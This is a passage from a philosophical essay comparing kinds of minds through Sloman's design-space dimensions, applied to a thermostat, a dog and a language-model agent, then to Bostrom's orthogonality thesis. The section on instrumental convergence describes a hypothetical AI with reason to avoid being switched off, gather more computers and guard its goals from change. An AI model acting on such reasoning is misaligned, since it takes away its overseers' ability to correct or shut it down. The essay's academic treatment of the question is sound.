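A utility function also doesn't have to be stored anywhere in the system. Suppose an agent can compare any two outcomes in a finite set, and its preferences are consistent: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. We can then number the outcomes so that it always prefers the one with the higher number. (Comparing gambles on outcomes requires further assumptions.) Someone could therefore accept everything Beaudoin and Sloman say about generators and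 filters and still claim that one ranking represents all the agent's choices.

Beaudoin and Sloman had two objections to putting all motives on a numerical scale. One was that people often act on information that isn't a quantity. For example, a committee member may oppose any proposal that discriminates unfairly, or a person may decide to do one thing unless another happens. They said we could represent the committee member's rule by an infinitely large number, but the rule need not take that form in his mind. This is true, but it isn't an objection to using the numbers only to describe choices.

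Their other objection was that people can't always rank their goals. One goal may be good for someone's health and another for her friendships, and even if we could measure both benefits precisely, there might be no common scale for comparing them. Even if she calls the goals equally good, they often aren't exactly equal, because a slight improvement to one doesn't make it better than the other. A single utility function can't represent this, because it gives each goal a number. Either one number is larger, or the two are equal and the slightest increase in one makes it larger.

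Beaudoin and Sloman also claimed that people's preferences are sometimes intransitive, so that someone might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. A defender of utility can reply that such preferences are mistakes. Someone with them might pay a little to swap C for B, a little more to swap B for A, and a little more to swap A for C, ending up with C again and less money. On this view, utility theory is about how to choose well and need not describe how people actually choose. The objections are therefore stronger against utility as a description of people than as a plan for building a nursemaid, whose designer could decide how much each baby counts.

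The more serious problem for Sloman's purposes is that a ranking of outcomes leaves out the process that leads to a choice. It doesn't specify what makes the nursemaid consider a missing baby at time 16, whether this interrupts its planning, or what it does with the unfinished plan. A nursemaid that has to deal with ten problems one at a time can take them in 3,628,800 possible orders. A utility function might rank them all, but the nursemaid still needs some way to find a good one before the babies' batteries run out. A clever program wouldn't have to check every order, but that would be because of its procedures rather than the ranking.

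Two nursemaids with the same utility function could therefore differ as the two spreadsheet programs did. One might recalculate everything after each signal, while the other filtered its signals, postponed goals and repaired its existing plans. The four motive and plan dimensions cover this difference, which the utility function omits.

A defender of utility could include the delay caused by thinking in the calculation. The nursemaid would then think about a problem as long as the likely improvement in its decision was worth the delay. But estimating that improvement also takes time, so the nursemaid would need to decide how long to spend on the estimate. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) raises a related difficulty about choosing goals. If we justify our preferences by a higher set, we seem to need a still higher set to justify those, and so on without end. The paper also argues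 that traditional accounts, which select goals by their value, are viciously circular. They would be circular if what counts as valuable already depended on the goal.

A working system can avoid the endless series by having a rule that it applies without first deciding whether to apply it. The nursemaid's attention filter is such a rule. It compares a signal's insistence with a threshold in almost no time. But if the threshold is badly set, the nursemaid may spend the day on minor problems while babies fall into ditches. It could correct the threshold only if it monitored its own deliberation and had a motive to improve it.

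## Placing real systems on the map, and whether the dimensions are independent

The nursemaid is fairly easy to classify because Beaudoin and Sloman invented it and could specify what was inside it. Existing systems are harder to classify, including a household thermostat, the vision program POPEYE, a dog, and a 2026 language-model agent. Sloman wrote about the first three. Ball (2022) quotes a passage of the chapter that includes dogs among creatures with different sorts of mind. Ball also reports that thermostats and similar devices belong at the simple end of Sloman's space.

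The agent consists of a language model, a program that controls it, tools such as a web browser or an email account, and files of saved notes. The program sends the model text containing instructions, saved notes and any recent news, and the model returns text containing either an answer or a request to use a tool. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model reports that the job is done. The model can also request that a note be kept, which the program saves in a file and can load days later. Suppose somebody has asked such an agent to organise a workshop for forty people.

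The table's entries are reconstructions and don't come from Sloman or Yampolskiy. In the last column, the word "alone" introduces the answer for the language model without its controlling program, tools and notes, if that answer is different.

| Dimension | Thermostat | POPEYE | Dog | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative or structural | Quantitative | Structural | Both | Structural |
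| Continuous or discrete | Both | Discrete | Both | Discrete |
| Complexity of stored instructions | Almost none | Moderate | Unclear what to count | High |
| Serial or parallel | Serial, trivially | Parallel | Parallel | Both |
| Distributed or fundamentally parallel | Doesn't arise | Distributed | Fundamentally parallel | A mixture; alone, fundamentally parallel |
| Connected to an environment | Yes | No | Yes | Yes; alone, no |
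| Moving | No | No | Yes | No |
| Models others | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Logical inference | No | Disputed | Disputed | Yes, with errors |
| Fixed or re-programmable | Fixed | Fixed | Re-programmable | Re-programmable; alone, disputed |
| Self-aware | No | No | Disputed | Disputed |
| Goals never clash, or need selection | Never clash | Doesn't arise | Need selection | Need selection |
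| Meta-motives | No | No | Probably not | Disputed |
| Can delay goals | No | Doesn't arise | Disputed | Yes; alone, no |
| Static or dynamic plan | Doesn't arise | Doesn't arise | Dynamic, if it plans | Dynamic; alone, static |

### The disputed entries

Saying that a question doesn't arise for a system is different from answering "no". A thermostat has no plan, so the question of whether its plan is static doesn't arise. POPEYE had a task, finding the word in a picture, but it could not represent a different task or choose between the two. Yampolskiy's pairs of opposites don't cover such cases.

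POPEYE counts as parallel because several of its levels worked at once, although the computer it ran on almost certainly had a single processor. The entry for inference is disputed because the program's guess at a missing letter was valid only under assumptions that might be false.

We are uncertain about the dog mostly because we don't know its design. In a story that goes back to the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus, a hunting dog comes to a place where three paths meet, sniffs at two of them, finds no scent, and runs down the third without sniffing. It may have reasoned that its quarry took one of the three paths, but not either of the first two, so it must have taken the third. But a dog that tried the paths in turn and grew more excited each time might do the same. To tell which explanation is right, an experimenter would have to vary the problem, because a dog that relies on the form of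 the argument should also manage with three boxes or three people.

Burying a bone raises a similar difficulty. It looks like postponing a meal, but a full stomach might trigger the burying, and hunger and a familiar smell might later trigger the digging, without the dog storing a goal in between. Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, gives a general reason to expect such cases. An evolved or trained system that never considers its options in advance can produce the same behaviour as one that does, although it may have to store many more special cases. The two should therefore behave differently in situations that neither evolution nor training has prepared them for.

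The agent's entry for modelling others is disputed for much the same reason as the dog's. Suppose the agent moves the workshop to another room, and one speaker's automatic reply says she won't read her email before the day. A good agent will leave a message at the old room, because she believes the workshop is there. The model may keep her belief separate from the facts, as the warehouse robot did with Maria's. Or it may have learned from its training text that people who miss an email go to the wrong place. Both explanations predict the same message for a familiar problem like this one.

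### The model alone and the whole agent

Without its controlling program, the model replies to some text and stops. It can write "check again on Thursday", but nothing will happen on Thursday. The program can save that line with a date and call the model then, so the agent can delay a goal even though the model alone can't. Similarly, the model can write a plan with alternatives, but it receives no new information while writing. The agent can discover on Wednesday that the caterer has closed and change the plan.

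People would dispute the entry for re-programming even if they all agreed about the boundary. Training has fixed the strengths of the model's connections, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Yet a new instruction in the text can give the model a new job, much like loading a program into a computer. The new job lasts only while the instruction stays in the text, but with a file of notes the agent can keep it for months.

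Self-monitoring also depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. The evidence that a language model can detect its own internal states is limited, as Lindsey's experiments illustrated. But the agent may also keep notes on which venues it has tried, why it tried them and what went wrong. These notes are in high-level terms, they last, and the agent can use them for several purposes, so they meet much of Sloman's stricter standard for introspection. When the agent reads them, it is reading records of its own processes if its files count as part of the system, but only text from outside if the system is the model alone.

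Sloman's writings give some support for counting the whole agent. Ball quotes his observation in the 1984 chapter that "identical computers can have very different characteristics if fed different programs", and the same is true of identical language models with different instructions and tools. In *What sort of architecture is required for a human-like agent?* (1996), Sloman points out that a working system has architectures at several levels, from the hardware upwards. He was most interested in the large-scale division of labour, as in a building or a big organisation. At that level, the notes and the controlling program are parts of the agent, just as the model is.

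However, the boundary could then keep expanding. The agent uses the web, but it would be odd to count the whole web as part of its mind. A reasonable rule is to include whatever the system's own processes regularly write to and read from to control what they do next. That includes the notes and excludes the caterer's website. It also includes a person's diary, which may be more than we expect. Sloman might not have objected, since he suggests in the 1996 paper that we could regard a whole enduring society as a self-modifying agent with a distributed architecture.

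The right boundary for a system may depend on what we want to explain. We need the whole agent to explain how the workshop got organised, but the model alone is probably the better place to look if we want to explain why the agent misread an ambiguous email. Anyone using the table should therefore specify the system before filling in a column.

### An architectural account of AI in 2026

Luc Beaudoin, who wrote the nursery proposal with Sloman, applied the same approach to current AI in August 2026. In *Why You Can't Say AI Is—or Is Not—Intelligent* (Beaudoin, 2026), he argues that asking whether AI is intelligent is incomplete until we say which system and which theory of intelligence we mean. He recommends asking about a system's architecture, such as whether it can interrupt one activity because another has become more urgent, and whether it can monitor and change its own reasoning. He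 also treats failures such as brittle planning as clues about the architecture. If the workshop agent kept writing to a venue that had closed, we might suspect that it had no monitor for repeated failures.

Beaudoin stresses the difference between derived goals, such as buying a ticket for a trip, and the top-level goals behind them. He accepts that current agents can break up tasks, call tools and keep track of intermediate results. But he thinks a system that derives subgoals from a user's request differs in kind from one that generates top-level goals and manages them over time. He regards this difference as one of the most important discontinuities in the space of possible minds.

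Beaudoin's example of the second kind is an imaginary household robot that, while vacuuming, detects that its owner has collapsed and generates the goal of calling for medical help. He is clearly right to emphasise that this isn't a subgoal of vacuuming. But the robot's designer must have given it some mechanism that responds to a collapsed person, and one could describe that mechanism as a standing goal of keeping the owner safe, which would make calling for help a derived goal after all.

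The same doubt applies to the workshop agent. Suppose its user has written, "Tell me if anything threatens the budget." Three weeks later a supplier raises its prices, and the agent interrupts its work to warn her. The user supplied the condition, but nobody asked for that particular warning at that time. Beaudoin would presumably say that the goal still derives from her instruction. But the robot's goal depends on its designer in a similar way. The difference therefore seems to depend less on who supplied the original condition than on how many such goal generators a system has and whether it can add to or change them, and it could be a matter of degree.

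Beaudoin's remarks on attachment make the point about generators more precise. He argues that remembering a user doesn't make a system attached to her. An attachment changes what somebody notices and worries about, because it creates new motive generators and modifies old ones. An agent's note that a speaker is vegetarian helps with the catering order but probably doesn't affect the agent's motive generators. The essay discusses types of system in general and reports no tests of a particular agent, so it is more useful as a source of questions than as evidence for any entry in the table.

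### Counting the combinations

If the dimensions were independent, a system's position on one would not limit its position on the others. The following illustrative calculation, which is not Sloman's, shows how far from independent they are.

Complexity of stored instructions is a matter of degree, so we can set it aside. That leaves fourteen divisions. If each has two sides and every combination is possible, there are 2¹⁴, or 16,384, combinations.

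Some of these combinations make no sense. For example, the choice between distributed and fundamentally parallel applies only to parallel systems. The two divisions about parallelism therefore give three combinations rather than four, which reduces the total by a quarter, to 12,288.

Meta-motives also require the ability to select among goals, because a meta-motive can conflict with the motive it is about, as when someone wants a cigarette and wants to stop wanting it. This condition rules out another quarter of the remaining combinations, leaving 9,216.

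The last condition is that logical inference requires structural states, because a system has to match and recombine parts of its premises. Excluding purely quantitative systems that make inferences removes a quarter again:

16,384 × ¾ × ¾ × ¾ = 6,912

We can multiply the fractions because the three conditions involve six different dimensions. Conditions that share a dimension exclude some of the same combinations. For instance, representing somebody else's beliefs also requires structural states, but adding this condition rules out only a sixth of the remaining combinations, leaving 5,760.

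The condition about meta-motives is the most doubtful. A system might have a single goal and a wish to keep it, and those two motives don't conflict in themselves. They could compete for time if protecting the goal took effort that the system might have put into pursuing it. But a system with plenty of time might never have to choose between them, so this condition probably holds for most real systems rather than by definition.

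The total can also rise. The dog counts as both continuous and discrete, and allowing "both" as a third answer on that dimension alone raises 6,912 to 10,368, so the exact figure means little. The calculation does show that three fairly modest conditions exclude more than half of the combinations but leave thousands. Telling even the 6,912 apart would take nearly thirteen yes-or-no questions, compared with fourteen for the full set, so most of the divisions still add information.

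Dimensions can also be related without one requiring the other. In *Architectures and the spaces they inhabit*, Sloman (2002) conjectured that an animal with some ability to monitor and evaluate its own mental states can benefit from using the same concepts to interpret and predict others, and vice versa. For example, an animal that already has the category "looking for food and not finding it" can apply it to a rival. An animal could still have either ability alone, but if the conjecture is right, we would expect to find the two together more often than by chance, which a table of possible combinations can't show.

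### Unique descriptions and unlimited axes

Two years before Sloman's chapter, the AI researcher Jon Doyle set a much stricter aim for classifying minds. In *The Foundations of Psychology* (Doyle, 1982), he wrote that cognitive science should find classifications that together characterise each mind uniquely. Any two minds with the same description would have to be isomorphic, meaning that we could pair up their parts so that the parts of one were related to each other in the same way as their counterparts in the other.

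The fifteen dimensions fall far short of this. A dog and a wolf would probably get the same entries. So would the two spreadsheet programs that recalculate in different ways, although anyone who examined their designs could tell them apart. This is not a serious fault, because Sloman was looking for the major divisions among minds, not trying to identify individual ones.

Doyle also had a way to relate general descriptions of minds to detailed ones. He called the organisation of a mind a psychology. One person's psychology is a more detailed version of the general human one, so we can map it onto the general one by ignoring some distinctions. The dog and the wolf could then share a general description but have different detailed ones. Yampolskiy's list, by contrast, has only one level of detail.

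Doyle wanted to include psychologies that nothing in our universe could realise, because a wider class is sometimes easier to understand. For example, he noted that some facts about whole numbers are easiest to prove using complex numbers. Sloman made a similar comparison in 2004, when he argued that researchers should study emotions as part of a larger class of mental states. But Doyle's introduction doesn't supply the classifications needed to achieve his aim, and he even allowed that it might be impossible to define the class of all possible minds in advance.

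Ivan Havel's "intelligence space" has an axis for every conceivable ability. In the passage that Yampolskiy quotes, some axes have a measurable scale, some have only an order from weaker to stronger, and some have only two values, present and absent. Every individual intelligence has exactly one point in the space. However, two systems that have the same abilities but use different methods can share a point, so Havel's scheme doesn't meet Doyle's aim unless the methods themselves count as abilities.

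Havel's axes are also even less independent than Sloman's dimensions. If multiplying two-digit numbers and multiplying three-digit numbers are separate abilities, they get separate axes, although almost any system that can do the second can do the first. We could keep dividing abilities this way indefinitely, so a long list of axes can look very detailed while mostly repeating the same information.

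One system could in principle be ahead of another on all of Havel's axes. Sloman expected "not two but many extremes" (quoted by Ball), and on several of his dimensions neither end is better. For example, whether a serial or a parallel design is preferable depends on what the system has to do.

### Designs and the requirements they have to meet

By 1996, Sloman had added niche space, the space of possible sets of requirements (niches), to the map alongside design space, the space of possible designs for behaving systems. He wanted to understand how the two spaces are related.

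A thermostat has to be cheap, use hardly any power and work for years without attention. A language-model agent with a temperature sensor could also switch the boiler on and off, but it would cost more and have many more ways to go wrong. If the job is to organise a workshop, though, the thermostat is useless. We can't say which design is better without specifying a niche, and even then there are usually trade-offs. One agent might be faster while another makes fewer mistakes, and somebody choosing between them would have to decide how much each difference mattered.

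In the Turing test, a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation. Sloman regarded this as a tiny region of niche space, because a machine that passed easily might still be unable to learn to fly an airliner safely.

Learning involves a trade-off too. Many mammals can walk and even run with the herd soon after birth, while a newborn human can do very little and looks like a poor design if we compare only their abilities at that age. Sloman suggested that we also consider the potential for change, and he thought the human architecture's ability to modify itself might be one of its most important features. A label such as "fixed" or "re-programmable" doesn't record the early helplessness that accompanies the ability to learn.

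Niches change as well. Each animal is part of the environment of others, so when a predator becomes faster, its prey faces new requirements. Sloman therefore wanted to study trajectories, the routes by which one design can turn into another. Frogspawn can become a tadpole and then a frog within one life, but he suspected that nothing could turn a frog's egg into a giraffe. Some changes are smooth, such as an increase in processing speed. Others are discontinuous, such as adding a notation that lets a system nest structures to any depth.

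This way of thinking assumes that designs have parts we can identify, but Sloman acknowledged that they might not. Researchers had used simulated evolution to produce neural networks that controlled robots successfully but seemed impossible to understand. The language model inside the workshop agent presents a similar problem, because training set its connection strengths and no engineer chose what each part should do. Sloman replied that a system that looks unintelligible at one level may have important features at a higher level, which we could understand if we developed the right concepts. He again opposed the view that minds are tangled collections of mechanisms that happen to work in *Can we design a mind* (Sloman, 2002). His hope is reasonable, but even if a higher-level description exists, we may not find it.

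### The three-layer grid

CogAff, Sloman's later scheme for comparing architectures, divides mechanisms into perception, central processing and action. It also divides them into reactive, deliberative and self-monitoring mechanisms, the last of which Sloman called "meta-management". Together, the two divisions give a grid of nine boxes.

A reactive mechanism responds as soon as the right conditions occur, unless another mechanism blocks it. It can settle a conflict by letting one response suppress another, but it can't represent several possible actions and compare them before acting. A deliberative mechanism can do this, even for actions with many steps. A self-monitoring mechanism observes, evaluates and helps control what goes on inside the system.

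The examples of perception and action in this table come from Sloman's 2004 paper. The examples of central processing are reconstructions, as is the exact placement of some of the others.

| | Perception | Central processing | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-monitoring | Seeing happiness in a face | Detecting that a plan keeps failing | Greeting a friend |
| Deliberative | Seeing danger in a rotten tree | Comparing two routes before setting out | Parking a car |
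| Reactive | Detecting a flash | Triggering a fixed response | Contracting a muscle |

Seeing happiness belongs in the top row because it requires concepts for mental states. Sloman pointed out that a neural network trained to label pictures of faces as "happy" or "sad" lacks these concepts. It applies the words without connecting them to anything else about happiness or sadness.

The thermostat has something in each of the three reactive boxes and nothing above them. POPEYE had several layers of perception and an empty action column, which is a much better description than "not connected". The dog fills the reactive row and probably some of the deliberative one. The agent is strongest in the deliberative row, since it can write out two plans for the workshop and compare them before it emails anybody. Its reactive row may contain only a few rules in the controlling program, such as one that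 halts everything if the agent tries to spend more than a fixed sum. Sloman called mechanisms of this sort alarms because they can quickly reorganise a whole system.

The connections between boxes matter at least as much as the boxes. Nine boxes, each either empty or filled, give 512 combinations. There are 72 possible one-way connections between them, and since a designer can include or leave out each one, they give about 4.7 × 10²¹ arrangements. Two agents could have the same boxes filled and behave very differently because the alarm can interrupt the planner in only one of them.

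The grid covers several of the 1984 dimensions. Connection to an environment becomes the perception column, and movement becomes the action column. These columns are more informative than two yes-or-no entries because each has layers. Logical inference, plans, and the ability to delay goals mostly fit in the deliberative row. Self-awareness, meta-motives, and at least part of the ability to model others fit in the top row.

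Sloman kept two further dimensions outside the grid. In the 2004 paper he still distinguished single values from structures of varying depth, but he treated this as a difference in the forms of representation a mechanism uses. He separately asked whether an architecture develops over time, which covers part of the division between fixed and re-programmable systems.

The remaining dimensions have no clear place in the grid, which doesn't separate continuous from discrete systems or rank the complexity of stored instructions. It also omits both divisions about parallelism, because Sloman assumes that many mechanisms work at the same time. That is reasonable for animals and robots but less so for the workshop agent, whose controlling program may wait for each reply from the model before doing anything else.

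Sloman described the grid as a crude first draft. One difficulty was that researchers used the same names for different mechanisms. Some called a mechanism deliberative if it merely selected the strongest of several competing signals. Sloman called that kind "proto-deliberative" and reserved "deliberative" for mechanisms that compare structured descriptions of possible actions. By his standard, a language model isn't yet deliberating when it picks the most likely next word, although the agent may be deliberating when it uses thousands of those words to compare two venues.

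The division between goals that never clash and goals that need selection applies to more than one row. A frightened, hungry dog may settle the conflict reactively, when fear suppresses the urge to eat, whereas the workshop agent can compare a cheap venue with one that has step-free access and give reasons for its choice. We can use the grid to classify how each of them resolves the conflict, but we would need a separate description of what they want.

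## Which dimensions anticipate the distinction between capabilities and goals

Writers on the risks of AI now rely heavily on the difference between what a system can do and what it aims at. Sloman's list has entries about motives as well as entries about inference and learning, so it is tempting to conclude that he had drawn this distinction by 1984. Whether he had depends on which of three claims we mean:

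- We can describe a system's capabilities without describing its goals, and the other way round.
- Capabilities and goals can vary independently, so a system with given capabilities could have almost any goals.
- Becoming more capable does not lead a system towards any particular goal.

Two properties can be described separately even if they don't vary independently. For example, we can describe a person's age separately from her years of work experience, but nobody aged ten has worked for twenty years. Even if every combination is possible, some may be much more likely than others. We can put a marble anywhere in a bowl, but it rolls to the bottom when we let go. Similarly, systems might tend to end up with the same goals as they become more capable, even though other goals were possible.

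### Bostrom's thesis

The best-known statement of the distinction is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) called intelligence and final goals "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake. According to the thesis, an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could in principle have more or less any final goal. Bostrom's examples include an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

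Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His main argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A satellite navigation device, for instance, uses the same procedure to find the fastest route to any destination, and if the destination is a bank, it works the same way whether the driver wants to deposit money or rob it.

This narrow definition protects the thesis from several objections. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains except those that fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at predicting and planning. The thesis could also hold even if there are objective moral facts that motivate anyone who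 fully understands them, because an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever ability it takes to understand those facts.

The definition excludes moral understanding, which is the most promising route from intelligence to good goals, so one could object that it makes the thesis too easy to defend. That objection is fair if the question is whether a *wise* agent could have terrible goals. But Bostrom wanted to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system can be powerful without being wise. *Arguing orthogonality published form*, a later discussion of the thesis, suggests replacing "intelligence" with "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" because the word has too many connotations.

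Bostrom finds some support in the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who thought that beliefs can't motivate anyone to act without a desire. If Hume was right, an agent won't acquire new motives merely because its intelligence leads it to new beliefs. However, the thesis doesn't depend on Hume. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be extremely intelligent without acquiring those beliefs. Someone might also build a highly intelligent system so alien that nothing in it clearly corresponds to a belief or a desire.

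Bostrom also qualifies the thesis. A very unintelligent system might be unable to have very complex motivations, because they would take too much memory. For motivations to count as the agent's own, they may also have to be integrated with its decision-making, which takes more processing power. An intelligent mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Finally, the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and Bostrom adds that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal might still be very hard in practice.

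The thesis therefore assumes that we can describe capabilities and goals separately, and asserts, with these qualifications, that they can vary independently. It supports only part of the claim that greater capability leads to no particular goal. If a brilliant agent could have almost any final goal, then brilliance doesn't guarantee any of them, but it might still make some more likely. Bostrom is careful to conclude only that we can't assume a superintelligence will necessarily share values such as benevolence. Yampolskiy drops the "more or less" when he summarises the thesis, and reports Bostrom as arguing that a system can have any combination of intelligence and goals.

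We also have to limit the claim about greater capability to final goals. The second thesis in Bostrom's paper, *instrumental convergence*, is that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. The sand counter can't finish counting if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to stay on, and more computers would help it check the count. A more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise such reasons, so greater capability may lead to particular intermediate goals.

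### Are motives listed apart from abilities?

The best evidence that the 1984 chapter anticipated the distinction between capabilities and goals is that its dimensions include motives as well as inference, learning and modelling others. In Yampolskiy's list, the four labels about goals and plans are consecutive, between the labels for re-programming and self-awareness. This is weak evidence that Sloman treated them as a group, because the order might be Yampolskiy's.

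Sloman's own words give less support to the idea that he anticipated the distinction between capabilities and goals. In a passage that Ball quotes, Sloman described the first of his two surveys as a classification of "different sorts of abilities, capacities or behavioural dispositions". Dispositions differ from abilities, since a dog may be able to bite a visitor without being disposed to do so. By mentioning dispositions, Sloman made room for what a system tends to do. But he put them in the same classification as abilities, and in his next sentence he said that we can then describe minds "in terms of what they can and can't do". In this passage, at least, he didn't treat the difference as important.

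Sloman's 1978 book separates abilities from desires more clearly. He wrote that a self-modifying program could acquire new motivations as well as new facts and skills. In the epilogue he feared that people would deliberately limit the minds of robots, manipulating both their desires and their intellectual potential, which treats the two as things a designer could adjust. His "favourite proof" that there is no benevolent god was that a good god wouldn't create mice and men with powerful desires but without the abilities to fulfil them. The proof is partly a joke, but it works only if desires and abilities can be badly matched.

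The book is therefore good evidence that Sloman could describe capabilities and motives separately six years before the chapter, but it doesn't show that he designed the 1984 dimensions to separate them.

### Two agents with opposite aims

Suppose a town council has to decide whether to build a bypass. Two groups of residents each set up an agent like the one that organised the workshop. Both agents have the same language model, controlling program and tools, and each has a budget of £500. Their instructions differ by one word. One agent has to get the council to *approve* the bypass, and the other has to get the council to *reject* it.

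Both agents work out that the result depends on a councillor who worries about flooding. One looks for evidence that the new drains would reduce flooding, and the other for evidence that the extra tarmac would increase it. Both decide to write to her after the council's budget meeting, because she will be too busy to read anything before then. When the council publishes a flood survey, both rewrite their letters. Each also has to choose between leaflets and an engineer's opinion, because it can't afford both.

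The two agents get the same entry on all fifteen dimensions, although one can succeed only if the other fails. Both have structural states, can delay goals, and revise their plans. Their stored instructions are equally complex, because swapping one word for another doesn't make them more elaborate. The disputed entries also match. If we decided that one agent really models the councillor's beliefs, we would have to say the same of the other.

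From the agents' position on the map, we could predict that either would wait for a good moment and change a letter that no longer fitted the facts, but not which side it would take. If we knew only an agent's goal, we could predict its side but not whether it could wait. Bostrom's two axes put the two agents at different points because their goals differ, but they could give the same position to two systems with the same goal and equal skill, even if only one of them could interrupt its planning when the flood survey came out.

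The label "goal consistency vs goal selection" comes closest to recording goal content, if it concerns whether a system's goals can clash. Suppose both groups also tell their agents to protect a meadow that the bypass would cross. The agent in favour of the bypass now has two conflicting goals, while its opponent can pursue both of its goals at once. Whether goals clash therefore depends on their content as well as on the circumstances. But the label doesn't separate the agents either, because both already have to choose between leaflets and the engineer. Even where the entries did differ, we would learn only that one system had conflicting goals, not what either system's goals were.

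Sloman's wider approach includes goal content for some simple systems, because an architecture includes what each part does. A heating thermostat switches its boiler on when the reading is too low, while a refrigerator's thermostat switches the cooling on when the reading is too high. These opposite aims are part of the devices' designs, so Sloman's second survey, the one of virtual machines, would reveal the difference. The fifteen labels would not, since both devices have a single quantity, no plan and nothing to delay. It is harder to argue that the wider approach covers the aims of the two council agents, because those aims come from an instruction that the same architecture can store and replace.

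Leaving out the content of goals may be reasonable. There are only so many basic ways to handle goals, but there is no limit to what goals could be about, and a single sixteenth dimension would have to cover all of that variety. Yampolskiy has the same trouble when he discusses the goals of different minds elsewhere in his paper. He mentions minds with no final goals, minds with one high-level goal or a set of them, minds whose goals change at random, and minds with many goals of different priority. He had read Bostrom by then, but these categories still mostly concern how many goals a mind has and how stable they are.

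### When handling a goal is an ability

The motive dimensions overlap with capabilities. Delaying a goal, revising a plan and representing one's own motives are capabilities as much as planning and inference are, because they are things a system can or can't do. Yampolskiy's label for delaying a goal begins with the words "Able to".

Part of the list therefore ties the structure of a system's goals to its abilities, which seems to conflict with the claim that capabilities and goals vary independently. An example that comes from neither Sloman nor Bostrom shows how serious this problem is. In it, the version of the warehouse robot that can represent people's beliefs also has a thermometer and a heater.

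| System | Goal: keep the room at 20 degrees | Goal: make sure Maria knows where her box is | Goal: become more compassionate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Warehouse robot | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Person | Possible | Possible | Possible |

The thermostat can't have a goal about what Maria knows, because it can't represent Maria or her knowledge. The robot can have such a goal, but it can't represent its own motives, so it can't aim to change them. Only six of the nine combinations are possible.

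These three gaps are consistent with Bostrom's thesis. He allowed that a very unintelligent system might be unable to have complex motivations, and all three gaps are in the rows for the less capable systems. A person could have any of the three goals. Sloman's dimensions also help to explain the gaps because they identify the missing ability in each case, whereas Bostrom mentions only general demands on memory and processing power.

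The third goal in the table resembles one of Bostrom's examples, in which an agent has a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the type of agent that is motivated by values like compassion. In Sloman's terms, this is a meta-motive. A system that can't form meta-motives can't have this final goal, so a dimension that describes how a system handles its motives can also limit what those motives are about.

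The limits get weaker as systems become more capable, but they may not vanish. Suppose a brilliant planner had the final goal of always doing the first thing that occurred to it. If it could rewrite itself, it might remove its ability to plan, like Bostrom's intelligent mind that wants to be stupid. We could still build such a planner, so the combination of brilliance and this goal is possible, but it might not last.

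A more serious disagreement is over whether an agent can be highly intelligent while its motives stay fixed. Sloman wrote in 1978 that some robots would have to develop their motives in the light of experience if they were to cope with changing situations "with real intelligence and wisdom". Bostrom's sand counter seems not to need this. It could adopt and drop subgoals, such as repairing a broken sieve, without changing its final goal. If Sloman's "motives" include subgoals, the two views are compatible. If he meant that motives which serve no further goal must change too, he would probably have doubted that the sand counter could be very intelligent in practice. He did not argue there that such an agent is logically impossible, and the orthogonality thesis is only that it is possible.

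### Do capable systems end up with the same goals?

The 1984 dimensions are little help in deciding whether greater capability leads to particular goals, because they classify systems as they are, and the question is how systems change as they become more capable. Sloman expected the space of minds to have many extremes, but that doesn't settle the question either. Someone could accept that advanced minds will have very different designs and still believe that they will all discover the same moral truths and act on them.

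Sloman's 1978 book comes closer to the question. He thought a program could be built to construct its own goals and principles by trying alternatives and finding which were most satisfactory to live with. It could change its rules for generating and comparing goals, and even the mechanisms that made these changes, until its designers no longer recognised it. He described this as a kind of freedom, and accepted that such machines might acquire aims their designers hadn't foreseen.

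However, Sloman never says the new aims would be good. He hoped people would be "lucky enough" to produce machines with the wisdom to cure us of our prejudices, and thought the robots might be generous. If he had believed that any sufficiently intelligent machine would become benevolent, he would have had no reason to mention luck. This is some evidence that he rejected the idea that capability guarantees good goals, though the epilogue is playful in places and argues for neither side.

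Bostrom expects a capable agent to be much more protective of its final goals. An agent is more likely to achieve what it now wants if it still wants it later, so it has a reason to keep its goals from changing. If the sand counter started to care about poetry, it would count less sand. He lists several exceptions. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others would trust it, or drop a rarely used goal that took a lot of resources to store. He also observes that people often seem happy to let their goals drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what those goals are.

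The disagreement depends on how an agent evaluates a change to its own motives. In Bostrom's argument, the agent judges the change by its current final goals, so it will usually prefer to keep them. Sloman's program tries out a set of goals before deciding whether to keep it. But the program needs some standard for calling a set "satisfactory", and Bostrom could say that this standard is the real final goal. Sloman could answer that the standard may change too. Both designs seem possible, so neither argument shows what capable systems in general will do, and an engineer would have to know which kind of agent she was building.

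### Motives that serve no reward

Sloman returned to the source of motives in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation* (2009). He argued that a motive can arise because an agent's architecture contains a mechanism that creates it under certain conditions. The mechanism is like a reflex, except that its immediate result is a new goal instead of a movement. By contrast, many researchers assume that an agent wants something only because it expects a reward, such as pleasure or a higher score.

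Suppose a young animal sees an unfamiliar object and forms the goal of turning it over. The goal comes from a motive generator that responds to unfamiliar objects. The animal doesn't expect food or compare the pleasure of turning the object over with the pleasure of lying in the sun. What it learns may help it months later, when it has to find insects under a stone. Evolution can preserve the generator because animals that have it do better on average, even though no animal represents this benefit or acts to obtain it.

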